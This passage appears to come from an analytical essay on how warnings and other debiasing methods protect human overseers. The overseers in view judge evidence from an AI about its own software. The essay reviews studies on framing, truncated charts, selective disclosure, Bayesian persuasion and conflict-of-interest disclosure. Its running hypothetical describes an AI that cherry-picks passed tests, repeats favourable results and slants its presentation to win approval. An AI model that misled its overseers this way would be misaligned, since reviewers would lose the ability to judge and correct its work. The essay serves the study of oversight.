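Baumer and colleagues draw a parallel with a 1983 study by Schwarz and Clore, who interviewed people on sunny and rainy days. People were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer drew attention to the weather. Once people could blame the rain for their mood, they presumably stopped treating it as information about their lives. Similarly, someone who notices that the phrase "going up" has annoyed them may set the annoyance aside.

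But neither experiment on warnings shows that people restated anything. Baumer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know for certain whether their participants reflected on the frame. Those who saw the highlighting spent an average of 124 seconds on the opinion questions, and the others spent 113. The extra 11 seconds would allow little additional reasoning, and the difference could be due to chance.

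Another possibility is that warned people pay less attention to the framed statement. If an auditor ignores the tool's track record, its wording doesn't matter. The audit results fit this explanation somewhat. The warnings roughly halved reliance among people who had read the positive version and hardly changed it among the others, so both groups ended up near the level that the negative frame had produced. The tool was right four times out of five, yet warned participants moved less than a fifth of the way towards its figure. They may have had good reason to trust their own estimates, and the experiment had no neutral wording for comparison. But a safety reviewer who ignored the 96% success rate would avoid the effect of its framing and also lose real information about the software.

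An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by varying the tool's accuracy as well as the wording. If warned people restate the frame, they should still rely more on a tool that is 95% accurate than on one that is 60% accurate. If they ignore the track record, the difference in accuracy should also affect them less.

### Making people rework the material

Other procedures have the reader work with the material, so they depend less on how the reader responds to a warning. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 undergraduates three stories about medical treatments. Their debiasing procedure had people list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2013), in *On avoiding framing effects in experienced decision makers*, cite this study as evidence that such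 lists, together with a rationale for the choice, can eliminate the framing effect.

A list might help because someone who has to write down the disadvantages of a treatment that 90% of patients survive will probably write that 10% die, which restates the frame without anyone mentioning framing. People asked for a justification don't have to do this, because they can justify choosing the treatment by citing the 90%. This may be why, as Baumer and colleagues note, asking for justifications hasn't consistently reduced framing effects. Drawing a decision tree, which sets out the likelihood, costs and benefits of each outcome, has worked better. Thomas and Millar (2011), in *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults*, took the more general approach of encouraging people to process the problem analytically.

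One could also give readers the opposite frame directly. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami mention a 1996 study by Jou, Shanteau and Harris in which the framing effect disappeared once a causal explanation connected the two descriptions and made clear that they were equivalent. But printing both descriptions doesn't seem to be enough. In a pilot study with 64 Spanish undergraduates, Garcia-Retamero and Dhami gave some of them both the success rate and the failure rate of a counterterrorism technique. Those who read the success rate first rated its accuracy at 3.40 out of 5, and those who read the failure rate first rated it at 3.01, a statistically significant difference.

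This casts some doubt on the idea that people overcome a frame by restating it. Every student in those groups had the restatement on the page, and the first description still affected their ratings. It may matter whether people work out the second number themselves, or whether they understand why the two numbers express the same fact. Either way, a reviewer who mentally converts 96% into 4% may still be influenced somewhat by having read 96% first.

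Emphasis frames have no single opposite, but researchers have tested the effect of showing people rival frames. In a 2004 study by Sniderman and Theriault, people who favoured equality tended to oppose government spending when it was described in terms of higher taxes. The effect disappeared when they also saw the same spending described as a way to help people get ahead. Baumer and colleagues, drawing on other work, caution that rival frames cancel out only if they are equally strong, and that people who see both tend to return to the opinions they already held, which aren't necessarily better.

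In their main experiment, Garcia-Retamero and Dhami asked 60 senior police officers, with an average of 16 years in the force, to evaluate a fictitious technique for identifying which known terror suspects pose an imminent danger. In the positive frame, the technique had correctly identified 91 out of 100 suspects who went on to commit an attack, and in the negative frame, it had failed to identify 9 out of 100. Each officer saw one frame and then, a week later, the other, with the two sets of figures attributed to different countries. Half of the officers read the figures as numbers, and the other half saw icon arrays, in which circles stood for suspects and their colour showed whether the technique had identified them.

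Officers who read numbers were much more likely to recommend the technique to the Home Office under the positive frame (a standardised effect of 0.89). With icon arrays, the effect was 0.11 and not statistically significant. Only 37% of the officers who read numbers gave the technique the same accuracy rating both times, compared with 90% of those who saw the arrays. Only about 30 officers saw the arrays, so a small framing effect could have gone undetected, but the difference between 37% and 90% is too large to put down to chance.

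An icon array always shows both the successes and the failures, so the officers who saw arrays had more complete information than the others. The researchers ran the pilot study to check whether this difference could explain the arrays' effect. Students who were given both numbers in words still showed a framing effect, while students who saw the arrays did not. The researchers suggest that the pictures encourage people to process the quantities more precisely.

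None of the officers received a warning, and the procedure didn't require them to be suspicious or do extra work. This makes it attractive for oversight, but someone has to choose the pictures. The arrays also made officers more confident in their recommendations (an average of 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for numbers). Here the higher confidence accompanied greater consistency, but if the AI draws the charts, a misleading chart could just as easily raise confidence.

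### Bar charts that don't start at zero

Suppose the AI in the safety reviewer's file uses a bar chart to show that its new software, which succeeded in 96% of trial runs, is better than the old version, which succeeded in 93%. If the axis starts at zero, the new version's bar is only about 3% taller. If the axis starts at 90%, the new version's bar is twice as tall. Every label is still correct, and the reviewer can read both values off the axis.

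*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which people judged differences to be larger when a bar graph's axis was cut off, even after learning how this exaggerates them. Across the studies, 83.5% of participants showed the effect. That percentage doesn't measure how strong the effect remained after a warning, so it isn't comparable with the residual effects above.

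Expertise didn't help much either. Skill at reading graphs did not predict how strongly the cut-off axis affected people, and the axis misled PhD students in both quantitative fields and the humanities. The quantitative students were slightly more resistant when there was no warning. The warning may have taught everyone else what the quantitative students already knew, but that knowledge was not enough to prevent the effect.

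Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut*, point out that earlier researchers had mostly asked people how large a difference seemed, and that a visible break in the axis, meant to alert readers, had not removed the exaggeration. In their own experiment, they asked people to compare or estimate actual quantities, and found that cutting the axis had little or no effect on how well people judged the difference between two bars.

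The reason is geometrical. If a chart covers values from t to 100 and is L units high, a difference of Δ between two bars takes up

Δ × L / (100 − t)

units on the page. Raising t stretches every difference on the chart by the same factor, so the larger of two differences still looks larger. Percentage changes don't behave like this, because the visible height of a bar with value A is proportional to A − t. Suppose profits rose from 80 to 100 in April and from 40 to 48 in May, increases of 25% and 20%. If the axis starts at 30, the April bar grows from 50 to 70 units, or 40%, and the May bar from 10 to 18, or 80%. May now seems to have grown faster. Long and Kay found that cuts which reverse the order in this way were very likely to impair people's judgments of percentage changes, while cuts that preserve the order did little harm.

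So a reader can get the numbers right and still come away with an exaggerated impression. How much this matters depends on what the reader has to decide. If a reviewer's rule is to approve software with a failure rate below 1%, the chart is harmless as long as they read the axis. But if they have to decide whether the new version is "much safer", they may well base their answer on the exaggerated impression.

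Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*, found that a cut-off axis affected readers' judgments less than the accompanying story did. They showed 247 Americans a line chart of a fictional bird species' growing population and asked them to rate how good or bad the situation was on a five-point scale. Ratings were 1.86 points higher when the story described the bird as endangered than when it described the bird as a threat to the ecosystem. Cutting off the axis raised ratings by only 0.25 points.

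The chart affected people's estimates more. The true increase was about 16%, and people who saw the cut-off axis guessed about 9 percentage points higher than the others. Driessen and colleagues emphasise that this difference was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for skill at reading graphs. But their model also allowed the chart's effect to vary with skill, and the confidence interval for the chart's effect was almost four times as wide as before. The loss of significance is therefore poor evidence that the chart was harmless.

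A warning about charts also helps only with tricks the reader can recognise. In *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, a study of young adults in vocational education, participants often noticed that an axis was cut off but took it as a given. After seeing a correction, many more spotted it and called it misleading. None ever called three-dimensional effects misleading.

### What the reader cannot restate

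If a chart has a cut-off axis but accurate labels, a reader can redraw the bars from zero. As with a framed percentage, the file contains all the information needed to undo the distortion, though people may do this badly or still be influenced by the original version.

The safety reviewer's five passes are different, because many sets of evidence can produce the same file. The software may have passed anywhere from five to all twenty of its tests, so sixteen different totals could have produced this file.

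Charts can hide evidence in the same way. A line chart of failures that starts just after a bad month has no distorted axis for the reviewer to correct, and the reviewer can't tell from the chart what the missing month looked like. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) argues that interventions against misleading charts work only if viewers are already sceptical and trust the intervention. A forewarning might make the reviewer sceptical enough to ask what happened before the chart begins, but the reviewer would need other data to find out.

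## Evidence selected by an interested party

The safety reviewer can't restate the five passed tests in a neutral form, but can still ask how likely the AI was to produce this file if the software is sound, and how likely if it isn't. Under a few assumptions, these two likelihoods determine exactly how much an ideally forewarned judge should discount the file. Considering them also shows what the judge would need to know.

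### The right discount

Suppose each test passes with probability 0.6 if the software is sound and 0.4 if it is not, independently of the other tests, and the reviewer initially thinks both possibilities equally likely. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing it if the software is sound, divided by the probability of seeing it if the software is unsound. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the new odds. One pass has a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five passes, taken at face value, have a ratio of

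1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

The odds that the software is sound go from even to 7.6 to 1, so the reviewer's confidence rises from 50% to 88%.

This is correct if the AI ran only five tests, or if it chose five of the twenty at random. But suppose the AI shows five passes whenever it has five to show. Then the reviewer learns only that at least five of the twenty tests passed. The probability of that is 0.9997 for sound software and 0.949 for unsound software, so the ratio is

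0.9997 / 0.949 ≈ 1.05

and confidence rises to 51%. Unsound software passes eight of its twenty tests on average, so the AI will nearly always find five passes, and the file is almost worthless.

Suppose a warning persuades a reviewer to give the file half of its apparent weight. Because likelihood ratios multiply, the natural way to halve the weight is to halve the shift in the logarithm of the odds, which means taking the square root of the ratio. The square root of 7.6 is about 2.8, which makes the reviewer 73% confident. That is a large correction, but the reviewer is still 22 percentage points too confident, with a residual effect of about 0.6.

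Halving is not always too timid. The right discount depends on how many tests the AI ran:

| Tests the AI ran | Chance of at least five passes if sound | Chance if unsound | Likelihood ratio | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 1% | 7.6 | 88% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 2.8 | 73% |
| 12 | 94% | 56% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 15 | 99% | 78% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 95% | 1.05 | 51% |

The reviewer who halves the evidence is exactly right if the AI ran nine tests, too trusting if it ran more, and too suspicious if it ran fewer. A reviewer warned only that "the AI may be slanting the evidence" can't tell which row of the table applies.

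An overseer who knows the number of tests still needs to know how the AI chose which results to show. If the AI always shows every pass it has, five passes out of twenty tests mean fifteen failures. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5⁵ × (0.4/0.6)¹⁵, or about 0.017, and confidence should fall below 2%. So the same five results from twenty tests can justify a confidence of 88%, 51% or 2%, depending on how the AI decided what to show.

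Even a mild suspicion would help an ideal judge considerably. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI picks out passes and a 90% chance that it shows five of its twenty results at random. Random selection would rarely produce five passes, whereas picking out passes nearly always would. Seeing five passes therefore raises the probability that the AI picked them out from 10% to 71%, and the reviewer should end up 62% confident in the software instead of 88%. Few people would do this calculation unprompted, and it again requires knowing that there were twenty tests.

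### Assuming the worst

Overseers can avoid estimating the discount, at least in theory. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom analysed a salesman who knows how good a product is and can withhold facts about it but can't lie. The buyer assumes the worst compatible with what the salesman reveals. If the salesman expects this, he does best to reveal everything.

To see why, imagine products with a quality from 1 to 5, all equally common, and suppose that buyers initially treat a silent seller's product as average, a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 lose by staying silent, so they disclose. Buyers then realise that the remaining silent sellers have products from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 disclose as well. The silent sellers' products now average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also disclose. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from disclosing, so buyers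 can infer that a silent seller's product is a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

The safety reviewer could adopt the same policy and treat every missing result as a failure. An AI with twelve passes would then look worse if it showed only five. Because the policy removes the AI's reason to slant the file, the reviewer doesn't need to estimate how slanted it is.

But this works only under strong assumptions. The presenter must be unable to fake results, and showing them must cost nothing. The judge must know which conclusion the presenter favours and what information the presenter has. The judge must also draw the harsh inference, and the presenter must expect it.

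The assumption about the presenter's information fails because the reviewer doesn't know that the AI ran twenty tests. An AI that ran twenty tests and had fifteen failures can pass itself off as one that ran only five. If the reviewer always assumed fifteen failures, they would reject a lot of sound software from AIs that had no failures to hide. The assumption of free disclosure may fail too. If the summary has room for only five results, the AI would show five passes whether or not the software was sound, and the reviewer would be back at 51%.

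People don't reliably infer that withheld information is unfavourable. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another or withhold it. Informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this accurately on average, and those who expected more trusting responses withheld more.

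This means a judge's credulity does harm in a second way. The judge misreads the presenter's silence, and a presenter who knows this has less reason to disclose the missing evidence.

### When the judge knows everything

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a judge who knows exactly how evidence was selected can still be influenced by the selection. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants just verdicts, and gets a payoff of 1 for each just verdict and 0 otherwise. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

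With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30% of defendants and always be right. The prosecutor can do better than either with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Incriminated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
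| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so convicting them is exactly as likely to be correct as acquitting them, and the judge convicts. (If the judge preferred to acquit in a tie, the prosecutor could still get convictions by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people.) The judge convicts 60% of all defendants while knowing that only 30% of them are guilty.

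These verdicts are right in 70 of 100 cases, with 30 guilty people convicted and 40 innocent people acquitted. The judge did just as well with no evidence. The investigation is informative, since it clears 40 people for certain, but the prosecutor designed it so that only the prosecution benefits.

A warning would not help the judge, who already knows the prosecutor's aim and method and draws the correct conclusion from every result. The residual effect on the judge's beliefs is zero, but the prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as the truth would support. So if an AI controls which tests to run and aims only for approval, an overseer can be perfectly calibrated and still gain nothing from the AI's evidence.

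A higher standard of proof does help this judge, because the prosecutor then has to provide better evidence to win. The judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely because both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose the judge required 90% instead. The prosecutor's best investigation would then incriminate the 30 guilty defendants and only 3.3 innocent ones. The conviction rate would drop to about 33%, and the judge would be right almost 97% of the time.

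In the case discussed earlier, a warning that made a judge stricter about a fixed set of claims mostly traded one kind of error for another. Strictness helps more when the presenter can respond by producing better evidence. This advantage depends on a generous assumption in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, that the prosecutor can choose any investigation. If no available test could establish guilt with 90% confidence, the strict judge would acquit everyone.

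Kamenica (2019) says the theory concerns decision makers who understand how the information arises and respond to it rationally. Real overseers will often fall short of this. They may not know which tests the AI could have run, let alone which one it would choose in each situation. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the economist Tadepalli connects the model with persuasive AI but expects that defining every possible state of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

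### People who know that they have seen one side

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) reports an experiment on how far ordinary people fall short of the ideal judge. Students read background summaries of six legal disputes. Some also read both sides' arguments. Others read only one side's arguments and predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would vote for the plaintiff. The researchers told these students repeatedly, orally and in writing, that the 20 people had more information than they did.

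The arguments added no facts to the background, and the missing side's case was easy to guess, but students' predictions still leaned towards the side whose arguments they had read. Those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The gap widened to almost 5 votes in another experiment, in which actors playing lawyers delivered longer arguments on video. It was largest when both sides had strong cases, where a judge most needs to hear both.

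Everyone who saw only one side knew that they were seeing only one side, so these experiments don't measure how much the notice helped. They do show that one-sided evidence can still strongly influence people who have been given that notice.

One-sided evidence also made people slightly more confident. The students gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. These ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide among students who had seen one side and 11.1 among those who had seen both, although the first group was no more accurate and sometimes less so. Brenner and colleagues attribute the added confidence to consistency, since evidence from one side forms a coherent story that evidence from the other side disrupts. Yet when the researchers asked, 60% of participants said they would be more confident after reading both sides.

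A small change to the task was more effective than the reminders. In the last experiment, half of the 149 participants first rated whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This reduced the gap between the two sides' readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, people rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker, so they apparently hadn't thought about the other side's case until asked, rather than assuming it was poor.

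Someone who hears only the plaintiff's arguments can use them to guess what the defendant would say. A reviewer who is shown five passed tests has a harder time working out what was left out, because those results don't indicate how many other tests failed.

### A hint, or the exact rule

In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) compared a general warning with knowledge of how the evidence is selected. They gave each of 186 students in Valencia a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and showed the student every red ball but only about one in ten of the blue ones. After each round, the student guessed how many balls in the urn were red. One guess, chosen at random, earned €10 if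 it was right.

This rule makes the balls shown very unrepresentative of the urn. On average, the balls shown from an urn with 10 red balls include about as many red as blue, and those from an urn with 40 include nearly seven times as many red as blue.

One group of 62 students did not know that any draws were hidden. A second group knew that they were seeing only some of the five draws, but not which ones. The third group knew the exact rule. Since each type of urn was equally likely, about a third of all guesses should have been "60 red".

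| What students knew | Share of guesses that were "60 red" |
|---|---|
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |
| Some draws are hidden | 53.1% |
| The exact rule | 31.3% |

With the third group as the control, the general notice had a residual effect of 0.86, meaning that it removed about a seventh of the distortion. The exact rule removed almost all of it.

The notice didn't make people more cautious either. Students in all three groups were about equally confident in their guesses, and their confidence grew over the ten rounds. It should have fallen in the first two groups, because many of them were seeing almost nothing but red balls from an urn they knew to be at most 60% red. López-Pérez and colleagues think that people may well notice that evidence has been selected in some unknown way, find this too hard to reason about, and proceed as if it hadn't been. Training in statistics didn't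 protect the students. Those who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to overestimate the number of red balls, because they applied the mistaken method more consistently.

A warning that an AI "may be selecting its evidence" puts the reviewer roughly in the position of the second group. But the urn problem was easy once students knew the rule, and knowing the rule is not always enough.

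In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) gave participants a slightly harder problem. They had to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them further numbers that agreed with their guess and left out most of those that didn't. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

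In one round, most participants saw the numbers 150, 110, 150 and 110, but not the other two. The four they saw average 130, but the two missing ones had to be below 100. Such numbers are 70 on average, so the best estimate of the average of all six was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110. A control group, which also saw the two 70s on the screen, gave an average estimate of about 110. The participants who saw only four numbers gave an average estimate of 119.

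Few individuals corrected about halfway, even though the average of 119 looks like a partial correction. About half of the participants used a recognisable method consistently, and 87% of these either corrected perfectly or ignored the missing numbers completely. The average came largely from combining these two groups. When one reviewer's approval is enough, this split is worse for oversight than a uniform half-correction.

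Most people who ignored the missing numbers could have accounted for them. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers drawn from above or below 100, almost 80% of participants gave the right answer. A one-line hint to "pay attention to those randomly drawn balls that are not shown to you" reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 means ignoring the missing numbers entirely.

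A hint worked here and hardly at all with the urns because Enke's participants knew the selection rule. As soon as they thought of the missing numbers, they could fill them in with 70s. The students who heard that some balls were hidden had no such rule to work from. The safety reviewer needs to think of the missing evidence and also know the selection rule, in order to infer what that evidence is probably like. A general warning only reminds the reviewer that evidence is missing.

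Harder arithmetic also made people forget the missing numbers. Enke compared versions of the task in which every missing number had to be a 70, but the visible numbers were either simple (130, 130, 130, 130) or awkward (150, 104, 148, 114). Correcting for the selection was equally easy in both. Neglect was still about 0.3 higher with the awkward numbers, presumably because people were busy with the visible ones. A long technical file from an AI could have the same effect on a reviewer, even without any attempt to hide something.

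Experience didn't reliably solve the problem. Some of Enke's participants first did six practice estimates and learned the true answer after each pair, but they neglected the missing numbers as much as the others did. This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that people lack scepticism when they don't get repeated feedback. Six estimates may have been too few, or it may be easier to learn that silent people have something to hide than to learn how to correct an average. Overseers of AI will often get less feedback than either group, because a flaw in approved software may take years to be discovered or may never be traced to the decision to approve it.

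*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found selection neglect in an investment game where people could learn from other people's results. The bias was worse when those other people were more sophisticated. This makes sense if skilled investors are better at avoiding bad projects, since a record of only their choices makes investing look safer than it is to someone who forgets about the selection.

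### Repeating the favourable points

A presenter can also slant a complete set of evidence by repeating some of it. The safety reviewer's file might report a passed test in the summary, in a chart and in the conclusion, but mention a failure only once, on page nine.

Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, studied this with an imaginary search for a flatmate. In a hidden-profile task, the information people hear most often makes an inferior option seem best. Participants listened to recorded flatmates describing four applicants, A to D. D was a better choice than B, because D had six good qualities and two bad ones, while B had three of each. But the speakers repeated B's good qualities and D's bad ones, so participants heard seven good and three bad statements about B, and six good and four bad about D.

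The researchers scored how closely ratings followed the pattern of repetitions. People who heard every fact once scored −12.6, because the truth ran against that pattern, and people who heard the repetitions scored 13.7. A third group heard the repetitions but also read a warning that speakers might repeat some attributes, with the instruction "Do not incorporate these repetitions in your evaluation". They scored 16.4. The difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped.

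A more specific warning, which explained what each speaker wanted, worked much better in a later experiment with 95 students and twice as many facts. One speaker was studying with B and hoped for help with homework, another didn't want to compete with C for a parking space, and the third expected to fight with D over the bathroom in the mornings.

| | Facts heard once | Repetitions, no warning | Repetitions, warning | Residual effect |
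|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning about repetition | −12.6 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 1.10 |
| Warning about each speaker's interests | −7.7 | 28.3 | 9.6 | 0.48 |

The second warning removed about half of the effect, and the rest was still statistically significant. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the warning, because the recordings also differed. Warned participants heard the slanted repetitions about B, C and D in the voice of the flatmate with the motive, while the others heard everything about each applicant from a single speaker.

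The warned participants also became better at ranking the applicants by their real merits, partly because of the study's design. The speakers' interests gave participants reason to mark B down and C and D up, and these corrections happened to match the applicants' merits. If the flatmate who wanted help with homework had been promoting an excellent applicant, the same correction would have made the ratings worse. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that an AI is trying to get its software approved can predict which way it will slant the evidence, but still has to find out whether the software deserves approval.

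Warned participants also remembered the repeated facts better, later recalling 11.3% of them and 5.4% of the others, about the same advantage as unwarned participants showed. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the bias could return in later judgments, when people rely on what they remember. This is possible, but participants with the most lopsided recall didn't reliably give the most biased ratings, so the ratings probably don't come directly from memory.

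### When the adviser knows about the warning

Fiedler and colleagues used recorded speakers, who said the same things whether or not the listener had been warned. A live presenter might adapt. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Estimators saw a jar briefly from a distance and were rewarded for estimating its value accurately. Advisers could inspect the jar closely and suggest a figure. Some advisers also earned more if the estimate was accurate, while the rest earned more if it was high. Half of the estimators whose advisers were paid for high estimates were told about this conflict of interest, and their advisers knew they would be told.

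| Adviser's reward | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. Their estimates were about $6 below the advice when they knew about the conflict of interest and about $3.40 below it when they didn't. But the advisers raised their suggestions by $4 when the conflict was disclosed, which more than offset the extra scepticism. The estimates therefore rose by about $1.50, so disclosure left the estimators more influenced than before. Because this rise is small, it is safer to conclude only that disclosure failed to protect them.

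Cain and colleagues offer two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and they may feel entitled to mislead someone who knows about their incentives. Only the second reason assumes that the adviser has a conscience. If developers train an AI on the approvals of forewarned judges, training will reinforce whatever presentation still wins approval after the judges' discount, and that may well be a more slanted one. Warning judges only after training doesn't create this pressure, but it would return if developers trained the next model on those judges' decisions.

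Later studies show that the effects of disclosure depend on the circumstances. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned about an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A reviewer who reads a file alone and was warned by the company rather than the AI should therefore feel little of this pressure.

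Disclosure can also improve the advice. Sah reported in 2019 that advisers gave less biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest if the setting reminded them of a professional duty to put clients first. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. When they had to disclose it, more of them turned it down, and their advice became less biased. An AI's developers, not the AI, choose what its training rewards, so a rule that they must tell reviewers when they have trained a model to win approval could give them a reason to train it differently.

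## Warnings, inoculation and training against persuasion

The people guessing the value of a jar of coins responded to a disclosed conflict of interest by lowering the adviser's figure. That response suits numerical advice. When the advice is an argument, such as an AI's case for approving its own software, a warned person can also argue against it or refuse to change their mind because they dislike being pushed.

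### Arguing back and digging in

A warned person tends to counterargue, which means looking for objections to the message and for reasons to keep their present opinion. This takes motivation, time, attention and some knowledge of the subject. A safety reviewer who doesn't know how test results can mislead may want to object but be unable to find an objection.

A warning can provoke reactance, psychologist Jack Brehm's (1966) term for the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened, here the freedom to make up one's own mind. Someone who reads "this message is designed to change your opinion" can decide to resist before they know what the message is about. But resistance that doesn't depend on the content should block good arguments as readily as bad ones. Counterarguing has some chance of separating them, because bad arguments are usually easier to answer.

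The experiments that Wood and Quinn reviewed support counterarguing more than reactance. If reactance were the main cause of resistance, people should resist most when a warning announces an intention to persuade. But they resisted about equally whether the warning gave only the intention, only the topic and position, or all three. People who had to write down their thoughts between the warning and the message were especially resistant, which also suggests that thinking matters. These results don't rule out reactance, because few of the researchers measured what people felt. Fukada did in 1986, and found that people warned of persuasive intent worried more about someone manipulating their opinions.

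There is little sign that people's counterarguing distinguished strong arguments from weak ones. Wood and Quinn found no significant difference in how much warnings reduced persuasion by strong and weak arguments, though with so few studies they could have missed one. The result fits their description of warned people as defending the opinion they already hold rather than weighing the message afresh.

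All of the messages in their main analyses argued against the participants' existing opinions. A reviewer who has just received a new piece of software may not have an opinion of it yet, and it is then unclear what the warning would lead them to defend.

### How much a warning reduces persuasion

Wood and Quinn's two meta-analyses pool experiments from 1961 onwards. They measure effects in d, the difference between two groups' average attitudes divided by the standard deviation. A positive d means that the warned group's attitudes were closer to the message's position than the comparison group's were. This d is unrelated to d′, which measures discrimination.

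| Warned people compared with | Studies | d, fixed effects (95% interval) | d, random effects (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned people, after both had received the message | 17 | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.28) | −0.42 (−0.63 to −0.22) |
| People who received neither warning nor message | 7 | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.37) | 0.23 (−0.15 to 0.61) |
| Unwarned people, before any message had arrived | 20 | 0.37 (0.28 to 0.46) | 0.43 (0.28 to 0.58) |

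A random-effects estimate is a better guide than a fixed-effects estimate to a setting that nobody has studied, such as a reviewer reading an AI's file, because it allows the true effect to differ between settings. A fixed-effects estimate describes only the studies in the pool.

After the message, warned people were clearly less persuaded than unwarned people. The effect size was −0.38, which puts the average warned person at about the 35th percentile of the unwarned group. An earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies (Benoit, 1998) found an effect of similar size.

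The warning did not usually cancel the message, though. Warned people still ended up 0.21 closer to its position than people who had never heard it. This is the less certain of the two results, because the random-effects interval includes zero. Putting the two together gives a rough residual effect. If warned people moved by 0.21 and unwarned people by 0.38 more than that, then

residual effect ≈ 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.38) ≈ 0.36

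or about a third of the message's influence. The figure is shaky because the two averages come from different sets of studies. Only five studies made both comparisons. Three of them give residual effects of roughly 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. In the fourth, about joining the Peace Corps, warned students moved further towards the message than unwarned ones. In the fifth, the message itself drove people away from its position, so the ratio has no meaning.

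People in these studies were warned that someone would try to persuade them, not that someone might mislead them. Wood and Quinn also measured how far attitudes moved, not whether people ended up nearer the truth, and 10 of the 17 studies in the table's first row dealt purely with matters of opinion. The results therefore show how much a warning keeps people from changing their minds, which is valuable if they were right to begin with.

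### Telling a judge that the AI is an expert

The last row of the table is odd because people who had heard the warning, but not yet the message, shifted their attitudes towards the position they had been warned about.

McGuire and Millman suggested in 1965 that people who expect to be persuaded may agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. The results fit this explanation. People warned of an appeal from an expert shifted by 0.71, while people warned of one from a peer barely shifted (−0.04, though from only three studies). The shift was 0.88 when people read that the message had persuaded earlier audiences, and 0.34 when the experimenter simply told them it was persuasive. If the experimenter then cancelled the message, attitudes returned to about where they had started.

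Experiments by Hass and Mann (1976) suggest that these people were not just sensibly deferring to someone who knew more. Participants who learned that an expert had made a highly persuasive case, but did not expect to hear it, hardly changed their attitudes, even though they had the same evidence of expert opinion as those who did expect to hear it. Wood and Quinn caution that experts, persuasive messages and factual topics tended to appear in the same experiments, so the contribution of expertise is hard to isolate.

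A company might warn reviewers, "This AI knows far more than you do, and it has convinced most of our reviewers." The warning is meant to put them on guard, but it could move them toward agreeing with the AI before they see its message, because it combines the two features that produced the most agreement in advance. The evidence suggests that this harm would be temporary. Once people had received the message, neither the source's expertise nor the message's reputation significantly changed the effect of a warning. McGuire and Millman's participants had moved by 0.24 before the message, but afterwards they were no different from unwarned people.

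A temporary shift can still do damage if the reviewer makes decisions during it. For example, a reviewer who has read the warning but not the file may have to decide how many hours to set aside for checking it, or which of ten files to check. The company loses little if the warning describes how the AI's files tend to be slanted and leaves out the AI's reputation.

### Reviewers who don't care, or are busy

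Warnings worked when people cared about the outcome and had time to think, and otherwise they mostly didn't.

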